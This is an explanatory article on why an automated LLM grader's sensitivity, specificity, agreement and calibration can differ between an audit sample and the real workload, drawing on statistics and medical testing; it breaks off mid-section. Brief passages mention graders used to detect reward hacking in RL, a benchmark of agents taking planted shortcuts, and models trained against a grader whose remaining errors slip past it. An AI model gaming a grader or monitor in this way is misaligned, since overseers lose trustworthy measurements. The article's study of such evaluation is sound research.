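# When an automated grader's error rates differ between the audit sample and the real workload

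## What an audit of an automated grader measures

An automated grader is a system, usually a large language model (LLM), that marks the outputs of other AI models. It passes or fails each output against a rubric or an answer key, or picks the better of two. Researchers mostly call it an "LLM-as-a-judge", though "autograder" is also common. To audit a grader, someone compares its verdicts with trusted labels, usually human ones, on a sample of outputs (the audit sample). They then use the sample's error rates as estimates for the workload, meaning everything the grader marks afterwards, most of which no person will ever label. This assumes that the error rates are the same on both, which may not be true.

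Automated grading is attractive because it saves time and money. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work tasks, reports that experts needed over an hour on average to compare one set of deliverables. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that an automated grader with a single plain rubric sometimes matched or beat a small pilot group of non-expert humans, using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

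Automated graders are most familiar from benchmarks, where they use a rubric to score open-ended answers that have no fixed key. Safety testers use them to count how often a model complies with harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs, a grader can supply the reward or check for cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests LLM graders as cheating detectors. Each grader gives a score from 0 to 10, which is converted to a yes or no using a threshold calibrated separately for each grader and environment. Companies also run graders on live products, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, mentions capability assessments and release decisions that depend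 on graders' results.

The standard advice is to first validate an LLM grader against human judgements on a representative sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluators, recommends this. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a fairly careful example, five experts labelled outputs that three LLM graders had also scored. Exact agreement was 89% on one score, 92% on another and 66.7% on a third, which had five levels. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.77 to 0.84 between grader and experts. This was within the range for pairs of experts on every score, and the paper takes it as support for using the graders on the whole benchmark.

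A grader's accuracy on an audit sample may not match its accuracy on the full workload if the sample isn't representative. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, each of two LLM graders matched the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases. The researchers had deliberately picked hard cases, especially ones where the two graders disagreed, so the paper doesn't treat 76% as an estimate of their accuracy. Across all runs, the two graders agreed with each other 93.6% of the time.

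### The two-by-two table

For a grader that passes or fails, everything an audit can measure sits in four counts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) has a real set, from an LLM grader marking GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Scaled to 1,000 answers, its percentages give:

| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 612 | 9 | 621 |
| Grader fails | 108 | 271 | 379 |
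| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come out of this table.

- True accuracy (θ) is the share of outputs that are really correct: 720 / 1,000 = 0.72.
- The pass rate (p) is the share that the grader marks correct: 621 / 1,000 = 0.621.
- Sensitivity (q1) is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes: 612 / 720 = 0.85.
- Specificity (q0) is the share of incorrect outputs that the grader fails: 271 / 280 = 0.97.
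- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.82. It is 0 for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

This grader almost never passes a wrong answer, but it fails 15% of the right ones, often because they are factually consistent but leave something out. Its pass rate therefore understates GPT-4o's accuracy by ten percentage points.

An audit estimates sensitivity only from the correct outputs and specificity only from the incorrect ones, so even a large audit can estimate one of them poorly. If 90 of 100 audited outputs are correct, the estimate of specificity is based on only ten outputs.

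### From true accuracy to pass rate

The pass rate follows from the other quantities in two steps. A share θ of the outputs is correct, and the grader passes a fraction q1 of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is incorrect, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two kinds of pass gives

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

For the legal grader this is 0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.03, which returns the 0.62 in the table. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, a straight line. It starts at 1 − q0 when every output is wrong and climbs to q1 when every output is right. Its slope is J, so, as Collot and colleagues point out, a grader shrinks the true difference between two models by exactly that factor. (Run backwards, the same line turns a pass rate into an estimate of true accuracy.)

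*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a grader that passes 90% of correct outputs (q1 = 0.9) and fails 70% of incorrect ones (q0 = 0.7). Its pass rate is p = 0.3 + 0.6θ, where θ is the model's true accuracy. A weak model with a true accuracy of 0.30 gets a pass rate of 0.48, and a strong one at 0.90 gets 0.84, so a real gap of 60 points shows up as 36. The pass rate overstates true accuracy when θ is below 0.75 and understates it when θ is above 0.75. This is because wrongly passed outputs make up 0.3(1 − θ) of the total and wrongly failed ones make up 0.1θ, and these errors cancel out only at θ = 0.75. When few answers are correct, the grader has many chances to pass a wrong answer and few to fail a right one.

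The crossover is (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), so it varies by grader. For the strict legal grader it is about 0.18, so the pass rate would understate the accuracy of nearly any competent model.

The errors can be far larger than in these examples. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade the reasoning of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on multiple-choice law questions with a known answer key. The pass rate was 0.723, but the true accuracy was 0.334. On a separate third of the questions, sensitivity was 0.86 and specificity only 0.28, so the grader passed most of the bad reasoning. With those two rates, the formula predicts a pass rate of 0.77. Sampling error could explain the difference between 0.77 and 0.723, given about 370 labelled questions.

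### Why an agreement figure does not transfer

Audits seldom lead with sensitivity and specificity. *Reliability without Validity* notes that the established benchmarks for graders use raw agreement as their headline measure, and *Beyond Case Law* likewise reports its table as 88.3% agreement, which is (612 + 271) / 1,000. The trouble is that agreement also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs:

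agreement = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·q0

It is an average of the two rates, weighted by true accuracy. Here is the grader with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 again, with nothing about it changing from row to row:

| True accuracy θ | Pass rate p | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

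The grader's agreement rate would be 88% in an audit of a strong model's outputs but 72% on a very weak model's. Using kappa instead doesn't solve this problem, because kappa also varies, falling between θ = 0.50 and θ = 0.90 while agreement rises. The legal grader's specificity is higher than its sensitivity, so its agreement falls as the share of correct answers rises, from about 94% when a fifth are correct to 86% when nearly all are. Agreement stays constant across these workloads only if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal.

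Choosing a grader by raw agreement can lead people to the wrong one. Collot and colleagues compare two graders that look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are real violations. Grader A catches 76% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 85% of harmless responses. Grader B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on raw agreement, 90% to 85%, because most of the sample is harmless, but A scores higher on Youden's J, 0.61 to 0.49. A grader that never flagged anything would have higher agreement than both, at 91.7%, and a J of zero. The ranking by agreement also reverses once violations exceed roughly 27% of the sample, even though neither grader has changed.

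The probability that a passed output is correct changes even more with θ. For the grader in the table, 96% of passed outputs are correct when θ is 0.90, but only 25% are when θ is 0.10. Anyone who ships an output or keeps it as training data because it passed is relying on this probability.

### Errors in the trusted labels

So far the human label has counted as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, with any disagreement between people either absent or settled by a fixed rule. It is a strong assumption for hard material. For the deliverables in *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found that human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time about which was better, while the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Because the experts often disagreed with each other, it is hard to tell how much of the grader's disagreement with them was due to grader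 error.

Label errors can also make a measured error rate depend on θ when the real one does not. If a grader is never wrong, but people mislabel 5% of outputs at random, its measured specificity is 0.95 when half the outputs are correct. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct instead, people label 95 of the 100 incorrect outputs as incorrect, along with 45 of the correct ones. The grader rightly passes those 45, but the audit counts each as an error, so measured specificity drops to 95 / 140, or 0.68. Random mistakes like these make a good grader look worse, while mistakes that people and the grader share, such as accepting the same fluent but false answer, make it look better.

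The error rates an audit measures also depend on whose labels it uses. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM graders with clinicians on 50 items, judging whether a medical model had responded appropriately when information was missing. All four graders were more lenient overall than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than that clinician 16 times and stricter once. Grok, the most balanced of the four, was more lenient 10 times and stricter 4 times. The same graders would have had higher specificity if the reference labels had come from a more lenient clinician.

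*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined graders on software tasks such as summarising code, and found that pooling several people's labels into one often makes a grader appear to match or surpass humans when the raters themselves disagree. A pooled label averages out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than any one person's label. The audit in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws* makes this uneven comparison, because it measures the grader's agreement with pooled labels but bases the human baseline on agreement between pairs of people. However, it also reports kappa between the grader and each expert separately. These values are better evidence than the pooled figures, and they ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, still close to the human range.

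### Graders that compare two outputs

The same scheme applies to a grader that picks the better of two answers. One model is the target, and "correct" means that people prefer its answer. Then θ is the target's true win rate, and p is its win rate according to the grader. Sensitivity is how often the grader agrees with people when they prefer the target, and specificity is how often it agrees with them when they prefer the opponent. Fiedler notes that the pass-rate formula holds unchanged. Lee and colleagues apply it to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, they found that the raw win rates of all six target models were inaccurate.

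Collot and colleagues exclude pairwise grading because, they argue, its labels are naturally balanced and plain accuracy therefore suits it. That seems right if the label is "the first answer is better" and the order is random, but it does not hold for win rates. In the Chatbot Arena data, true win rates ranged from 0.21 for LLaMA-13B to 0.85 for GPT-4, so agreement measured on one target model carries over to another no better than it does in pass-or-fail grading.

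### Which numbers could carry over

The pass rate can be measured directly on the new workload, so there is no need to take it from an old audit. True accuracy on the new workload is unknown. Agreement, kappa and the share of passes that are deserved all change with true accuracy, so their old values are of little use once the mix of right and wrong outputs may have changed. By definition, sensitivity and specificity do not depend on true accuracy, and Lee and colleagues argue that they can stay fixed when the same grader runs with the same prompt on new material. This assumes that the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is right, and they concede that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption. Collot and colleagues make a similar assumption across models and list it among their limitations.

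## Working out what has changed since the audit

An audit's error rates are sure to carry over to the workload, give or take sampling error, when the audited items were drawn at random from that workload. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume this throughout their comparison of ways to correct a grader's score. Because the outputs that get a human label are chosen at random, neither an output's correctness nor the grader's verdict affects the choice. Audited and unaudited items are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Even raw agreement carries over, because the mix of right and wrong outputs is the same in the audit and the workload.

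Reused audits are seldom like that. A team labels a few hundred outputs in spring, and by autumn users are asking different things, a new model is writing the answers, or the provider has updated the grader. These changes do different damage. To tell them apart, it helps to write down what an audit observes about each item: its true label (correct or incorrect), its kind (whatever the records hold about it, such as subject, language or type of error) and the grader's verdict. By the chain rule of probability,

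P(label, kind, verdict) = P(label) × P(kind | label) × P(verdict | label, kind)

Any of the three factors can differ between the audit sample and the workload, and often more than one does.

### Base-rate, case-mix and behaviour shift

In a base-rate shift, only P(label) changes. The workload has a different true accuracy θ, but correct outputs look the way they did in the audit, and so do incorrect ones:

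P_work(kind, verdict | label) = P_audit(kind, verdict | label)

Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay fixed. Auditors often cause this shift themselves. To get enough incorrect outputs, a team may label a large pile, then keep a random 100 of the correct ones and a random 100 of the incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the two numbers deliberately, because a well-chosen imbalance narrows the confidence interval around the final score. The team's choice then determines the audit's θ, but the audit's two error rates still describe the workload.

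In a case-mix shift, P(kind | label) changes and the grader treats each kind as before:

P_work(verdict | label, kind) = P_audit(verdict | label, kind)

The grader's error rates within each kind of question stay fixed, but its overall sensitivity and specificity change because they are averages over kinds. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), a paper on graders whose traffic changes, describes a typical case in which the labelled data is mostly straightforward question answering, but the deployed grader receives more code and more factual questions designed to elicit wrong answers. The models' true accuracy will usually change too, since they do worse on some kinds of question than on others.

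A behaviour shift is a change in P(verdict | label, kind), which means the grader errs at a different rate on items that the records describe in the same way. The provider may have replaced the model without changing its name, or someone may have edited the prompt. A change in the outputs being graded can also cause a shift, for instance if they come from a new model that ends every answer with a confident summary that sways the grader. After a behaviour shift, the audit's error rates may no longer hold, even if θ and the mix of kinds have not changed.

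If the grader has changed since the audit, the team can run the new version on the audited outputs and recompute both error rates using the existing human labels. This doesn't correct for changes in the outputs.

### A grader that gets worse without changing

Suppose a grader catches 95% of obvious errors, such as an answer that contradicts itself, but only 60% of plausible ones, such as a fluent proof with one bad step. In the audit sample, 80% of the incorrect outputs contain obvious errors. Measured specificity is

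0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

In the workload, only 30% of the incorrect outputs contain obvious errors, and specificity is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705

The same grader, with the same prompt, now passes 29.5% of wrong outputs, up from 12%. If the workload's true accuracy is 0.70 and sensitivity is 0.90, the pass rate is about 0.72. Anyone who uses the old specificity to estimate accuracy from that pass rate will get 0.77.

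To correct the specificity for the workload, we multiply the specificity the audit measured for each kind of error by that kind's share of the workload's incorrect outputs, then add the results. This gives exactly 0.705, provided that the audit recorded which errors were obvious and which were plausible. If it recorded only "incorrect", we have just the overall figure of 0.88, which can't be separated by kind of error afterwards.

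Even with good records, one difficulty is that the new proportions are proportions of the *incorrect* outputs, and nobody knows which outputs in an unlabelled workload are incorrect. Someone has to label enough of the workload to find some errors and sort them by kind. For kinds that are visible without a label, such as language or source model, the team can instead estimate true accuracy separately within each kind, using that kind's own pass rate and error rates, and then weight the estimates by each kind's share of the workload.

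The other difficulty is that the new average may depend mostly on the rate that the audit measured least precisely. If the audit above had 100 incorrect outputs, only 20 of them contained plausible errors, so the 0.60 has a 95% margin of about ±0.21. That rate now has a 70% weight in the average. Even if the new proportions are known exactly, the re-averaged specificity has a margin of about ±0.15, compared with ±0.06 for the original 0.88. If the audit contained no examples of some kind of error, there is no rate for that kind to include in the average. Shihab and Afrin exclude this case by assuming that every group in the new traffic also appears in the old.

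### How these map onto the standard terms

The machine-learning literature classifies shifts by which distributions change, where x is everything the predictor sees and y is the true label. Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Under conditional shift, P(y | x) changes.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates the difference between label shift and covariate shift with a pneumonia detector. A clinic trains it on a year of chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show pneumonia, and for months it flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. During an outbreak pneumonia is more common but looks the same on an X-ray, so this is label shift. It isn't covariate shift, because the probability of pneumonia given the same symptoms has changed.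 A cough is much more likely to indicate pneumonia during an outbreak than in an ordinary month.

Label shift produces what this section calls base-rate shift. The predictor's verdict depends on the truth only through x, so if the predictor and the distribution of x given y stay the same, the distribution of the verdict given y does too. A grader's sensitivity and specificity therefore carry over. Lee and colleagues claim that their corrected score remains unbiased under distribution shift. Their formula takes sensitivity and specificity from the audit, so the claim should be read as covering shifts that do not change those two rates.

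Pure label shift, where only the base rate θ changes, seems most credible when someone created it on purpose, as with the balanced audit sample, and riskier to assume when θ has moved because the model or the questions changed. Lipton and colleagues defend the assumption on causal grounds: diseases cause symptoms, so there is no reason for the symptoms to change when more people fall ill. With graded outputs, causation runs the other way, because the text of an answer makes it right or wrong. When a model starts making fewer mistakes, the remaining mistakes may not look like the old ones.

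Case-mix shift is closest to covariate shift, and behaviour shift to conditional shift, but the match is loose. Lee and colleagues treat the true label as a function of the instance, so the same question and answer always get the same label. If x is the full text and the standard for correctness hasn't changed, P(y | x) can't change, and any change in the outputs is technically covariate shift. The two terms distinguish cases only when x is coarser, such as the recorded kind of item. Shihab and Afrin handle this by splitting a change in traffic into three parts: changes in the proportions of the recorded groups, changes in the items within each group, and changes in how labels relate to inputs.

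Changes within a group are harder to classify because the classification depends on what was recorded. In the example above, if the records distinguish obvious errors from plausible ones, the drop from 0.88 to 0.705 is a case-mix shift and can be corrected for. If they don't, the grader has become worse at catching "incorrect" outputs, which is by definition a behaviour shift. Much of what looks like behaviour shift may be case-mix shift along an unrecorded feature, which is a good reason to record more about each audited item than the audit needs.

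### Two explanations for one pass rate

The pass rate is the easiest thing to check on a new workload because it needs no labels. Suppose an audit found that the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9 on a sample in which 70% of outputs were correct. The pass rate in the audit was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Months later, the grader has marked thousands of new outputs, and the pass rate is still 0.66.

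A pass rate of 0.66 may mean that nothing has changed since the audit. But the pass rate would also be 0.66 if true accuracy had fallen to 0.6 and specificity to 0.7, with sensitivity still at 0.9, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. In that case 18% of passed outputs would be wrong, compared with 4.5% if nothing has changed. Collecting more verdicts from the grader won't show which explanation is right, because it would only measure the same pass rate more precisely.

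These two are not the only candidates, because the pass-rate formula is a single equation with three unknowns (θ, q1 and q0). Even with sensitivity held at 0.9, a pass rate of 0.66 is consistent with any true accuracy from 0 to 0.73, depending on the specificity. At an accuracy of 0, every output is wrong and the grader catches only 34% of them.

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, and with a predictor better than chance, the pass rate changes if and only if the base rate does. They turn this into a statistical test that needs no new labels. But the test assumes label shift, which is what is in doubt here. The pneumonia detector's jump to 5% points to an outbreak only if the X-rays of healthy people look as they did before. A new machine that puts shadows on X-rays of healthy lungs could produce the same 5%. Lipton and colleagues call the task impossible without some assumption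 about how the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes.

Looking at the outputs themselves, and not only at the verdicts, gets a bit further. Unlabelled text is enough to count how many items fall into each recorded group, and so to see that there is more code or more French than before. Shihab and Afrin build their method on such counts. The counts can't put a ceiling on the other two parts of the change, movement inside a group and a changed relation between inputs and labels. (They also prove that no label-free method can give a useful guarantee if that relation may change in any way at all.)

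Shihab and Afrin's experiments give some idea of how often group counts miss part of what has changed. They took eight graders and seven subject areas other than code, and moved each grader from every area to every other, making 336 transfers. For each transfer, they grouped the items by their text and used labelled samples to test whether the average correctness label within a group was the same before and after. The test rejected equality in 71 transfers, or 21%. It rejected none of another 336 transfers in which they changed only the proportions of the groups. The 21% is best read as a minimum, since a modest labelled sample will miss small changes, and Shihab and Afrin warn that failing to reject equality doesn't validate the old audit. A rejection doesn't identify the cause either, because a different mix of items within a group and a changed relation between inputs and labels can have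 the same effect on the average.

### The spectrum effect in medical testing

Medicine has used sensitivity and specificity for far longer than AI research has, and it has had the same argument about whether they are fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for clinicians, still calls the two rates "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes" and mentions the exceptions only in a parenthesis. This simple view is appealing because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so adding healthy people to the sample can't change it.

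People with the same disease differ from one setting to another. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to learn why many tests had proved valueless after an optimistic start. They found two recurring faults. Researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which could make sensitivity and specificity look falsely high. They had also sometimes failed to keep the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis used to check it. Audits of graders can have this second fault too, if the people who label the outputs have already seen the grader's verdicts.

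One of their two examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) test, a blood test for a protein that some cancers produce. CancerNetwork's *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* describes a study of 358 patients who came to surgery with colon cancer. CEA was raised in only 4% of those at stage I, but in 25%, 44% and 65% of those at stages II, III and IV. At these rates, the test's sensitivity would be about 35% in a study with equal numbers of patients at each stage, and about 16% in a screening programme where seven in ten cancers are at stage I and the rest are spread evenly. As in the case-mix example, the overall rate depends on the mix of cases, which here differ by stage of disease rather than type of error.

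The effect can appear within a single clinic. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) followed 366 consecutive adults whom clinicians were checking for a urinary tract infection. Before any test, the clinicians recorded how likely they thought infection was. Technicians who didn't know these estimates then ran a rapid dipstick test and a laboratory culture, which served as the truth. The dipstick's sensitivity was 0.92 among the 107 patients whom clinicians had thought more likely than not to be infected, and 0.56 among the other 259. The second figure is very imprecise, but the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Everyone had the same test in the same place, so differences between laboratories can't explain the gap. The likely cases had more of the characteristic symptoms, and the dipstick was better at detecting infection in those patients.

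Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why this should be expected. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. For example, a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at or above 7.0 mmol/L. A test measures the underlying quantity with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people who are close to the cutoff. If the whole population's glucose fell, diabetes would become rarer. The people who still had it would mostly be just over the cutoff, so sensitivity would fall. Healthy people would be further below it, so specificity would rise. In the researchers' simulations, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% as prevalence changed, even though the test's measurement error followed the same rule throughout.

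Base-rate shift and case-mix shift tend to occur together when correctness is a matter of degree. Essays and proofs vary in quality, and a rubric sets the passing threshold. If a model improves across the board, more of its outputs pass, and those that fail are more often near misses. This applies less to a sum with one right answer, though even there the working behind a wrong answer can be more or less convincing.

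Error rates can differ between the audit sample and the workload even when the base rate is the same. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, glucose-like values clustered around a single average, with many people near the diagnostic cutoff, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the sick and the healthy formed two separate clusters, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. An audit sample made up of excellent and hopeless answers resembles the second population and would likewise overstate a grader's accuracy.

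They also give an example of how this affects a decision. A family doctor reads two reports on an invented test for bacterial infection. One compared hospital patients who had infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The other tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. In the doctor's own practice, 10% of patients with the relevant symptoms have a bacterial infection. For these patients, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and a 50% chance using the second's. Both calculations adjust correctly for the base rate, but the answers still differ by 28 percentage points.

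Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled at least ten studies of one test. About a third showed a statistically significant association between the prevalence of the disease and the test's sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose, so a 20-point rise would go with a drop of 2 to 10 points. Within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by as much as 40 points between the lowest and highest prevalence. The reviewers didn't conclude that prevalence causes these changes, and the severity of disease or the way patients reach a clinic may cause both. The other two thirds showed no significant association, so error rates do sometimes carry over from one population to another. But they depend on the population as well as the test, and a changed base rate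 is a warning that the population may have changed in other ways too.

### Questions to ask about an old audit

Most situations involve more than one kind of shift, so it is worth going through all of these questions even after answering "yes" to one.

- Is anything about the grader different, including the model version, the prompt, the rubric and the threshold? If so, assume a behaviour shift, and run the new grader on the old audited outputs.
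- Would today's labellers give the old outputs the same labels? If the standard for "correct" has moved, the error rates have moved with it. This also counts as a behaviour shift, even if the grader's verdicts are identical.
- How did the auditors choose their sample? Balancing correct and incorrect outputs, with a random choice within each group, creates only a base-rate shift. Picking hard, clear-cut or disputed items creates a case-mix shift.
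- Do the prompts, subjects, languages or source models differ from those in the audit? That is a case-mix shift at least. Re-averaging can repair it if the audit recorded the kinds and has enough labelled examples of each. For any kind that the audit lacks, the old error rates are a guess.
- Has anyone trained a model against this grader, or used its scores to choose which outputs to keep? Then expect a behaviour shift, because the surviving errors are disproportionately ones that the grader misses.
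- If true accuracy is the only thing that seems to have changed, what made it change? A deliberate choice of sample is a good reason to treat this as a pure base-rate shift. A better model or harder questions probably brought a different mix of errors as well.

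## Using an audit from one subject or task on another

Suppose a team has audited a grader on physics answers and now wants to use it on biology answers, with the same model, prompt and threshold. Across several studies of cases like this, the change in a grader's accuracy ranged from almost none to more than 30 percentage points.

### Accuracy by subject

In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 3,989 answers that one model had written to hard questions in four sciences. The automated graders received the correct answer alongside each of these. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, matched the expert label on 95% of physics answers, 85% of chemistry answers and 62% of biology answers. The share of correct answers it passed fell from 97% in physics to 48% in biology, so a different mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the drop in agreement. A smaller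 model trained for grading, xVerify-9B-C, matched the expert label on 94%, 96% and 90% of answers in the same three subjects. A team that compared the two on physics alone would have narrowly preferred the general model, which was much worse at grading biology.

In medicine, how well graders agree with people seems to depend heavily on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorts published agreement figures by type of task. Agreement with people was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting facts from records, 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. These ranges come from different studies, so they are only a rough guide. Physicians also agreed with each other only 0.57 to 0.73 on the last group, so much of the drop may come from the labels rather than the graders. The choice of label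 can matter as much as the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes one grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Two audits of legal graders also gave different results. In *LexRubric* (2026), a grader agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59. The legal grader in *Beyond Case Law* reached 88%, but its labels came from two of the paper's authors, who were not lawyers and could see the official answer. The graders also differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the task. It would be a mistake to treat either figure as the general accuracy of LLM graders in law.

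The evidence is thinner for languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study in which GPT-4o's agreement with people varied widely by criterion, with a kappa of 0.42 for gender assumptions, 0.14 for gender mistakes and 0.03 for quality. Agreement was weaker in some low-resource languages, meaning those with little text to train on.

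### Harder questions

Difficulty can change while the subject stays the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning, and then grade one another's answers without a reference answer. They measured a question's difficulty by how rarely the models solved it. As questions got harder, the graders' sensitivity fell steadily, but their specificity showed no clear trend.

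The likely reason is that these graders tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one being graded. If a grader's own solution is wrong, it marks a correct answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked this by searching the graders' written reasoning for such mistakes, and found them in 39% of the correct answers to hard questions that were marked wrong. A more capable grader didn't help much on hard questions. In mathematics, the average of sensitivity and specificity on these levelled off at around 0.65.

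An audit on easy questions will therefore tend to overstate the grader's sensitivity on hard ones. The pass rate on the hard questions will then be lower than the audit implies, and correcting it with the audit's sensitivity will still underestimate the model's accuracy.

### Kinds of failure in research agents' work

*VerifyBench* and *Variation in Verification* use questions with definite answers. Research agents search for sources and write long cited reports, which have no answer key, so *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) plants the errors. An LLM editor inserted one specific flaw into a record of an agent's work or into its final report, and two annotators confirmed that the flaw was there and that the original lacked it. Each of 14 graders then scored the original and the flawed version separately. A grader detected the flaw if it scored the original strictly higher.

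The best grader in each category detected 46% of reasoning flaws, 55% of tool-use flaws and 48% of report flaws. A tie counts as a miss, so these figures are not comparable with a coin toss. Two graders detected none of the reasoning flaws, probably because they usually gave both versions the same score.

The detection rates also depend on the type of flaw. These are three graders' results for tool use:

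| Grader | Structure | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 49% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36% | 28% | 43% |

GPT-5.4 looks far better than GPT-5-mini on structural flaws and slightly worse on groundedness. The structural column covers only 11 cases, so its exact values mean little, but the gap of 10 cases to 4 is hard to dismiss. An audit of mostly structural flaws would mislead readers about how GPT-5.4 handles poorly grounded work.

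A grader's error rate also depends on how much it reads at once. GPT-5.4 detected 37% of reasoning flaws when it scored the whole record and 56% when it scored individual steps, so an audit of one procedure shouldn't replace an audit of the other, even when the model is the same. These flaws were planted and may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents produce naturally, so the rates are more useful for comparing types of flaw than for predicting error rates on a real workload.

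### Accuracy and calibration can fall separately

Many graders give a confidence score instead of a pass or fail, and people use it to decide which outputs to accept and which to send to a human. This only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the outputs that receive 0.8 are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between a score and the share of outputs with that score that are correct.

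A hypothetical grader scores outputs in four subjects. In each subject, it gives half the outputs a high score and half a low score, and it passes any output that scores above 0.5.

| Subject | Scores given | Share correct at each score | Accuracy of verdicts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited subject | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% and 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Subject A | 0.6 and 0.4 | 90% and 10% | 90% | 0.3 |
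| Subject B | 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% and 30% | 70% | 0 |
| Subject C | 0.9 and 0.1 | 70% and 30% | 70% | 0.2 |

On subject A, only calibration has fallen. The verdicts are as accurate as in the audit, but a team that accepts outputs scoring at least 0.8 would accept none. On subject B, only accuracy has fallen, and the lower scores reflect the drop. Subject C is the worst case because both have fallen but the scores are the same as those in the audit.

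A recalibration map is a function that turns the grader's stated confidence into a probability of being right. The simplest kind, temperature scaling, converts the confidence to log-odds, divides by a number T and converts back:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Here logit(s) is the log-odds of s, log(s / (1 − s)), and σ is its inverse. On subject C, T = 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.1 into 0.30, which removes the calibration error. This doesn't improve accuracy, because every score stays on the same side of 0.5. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

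If the team then applies subject C's map to the audited subject, the calibration error there rises from 0 to 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The map improves it from 0.25 to 0.21 on subject C but worsens it from 0.09 to 0.13 on the audited subject.

### Moving a recalibration map across eight domains

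*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests such transfers most directly. A small model answered 40 questions in each of eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, summarisation, coding, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and multi-step yes/no questions. The grader received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returned a number from 0 to 1.

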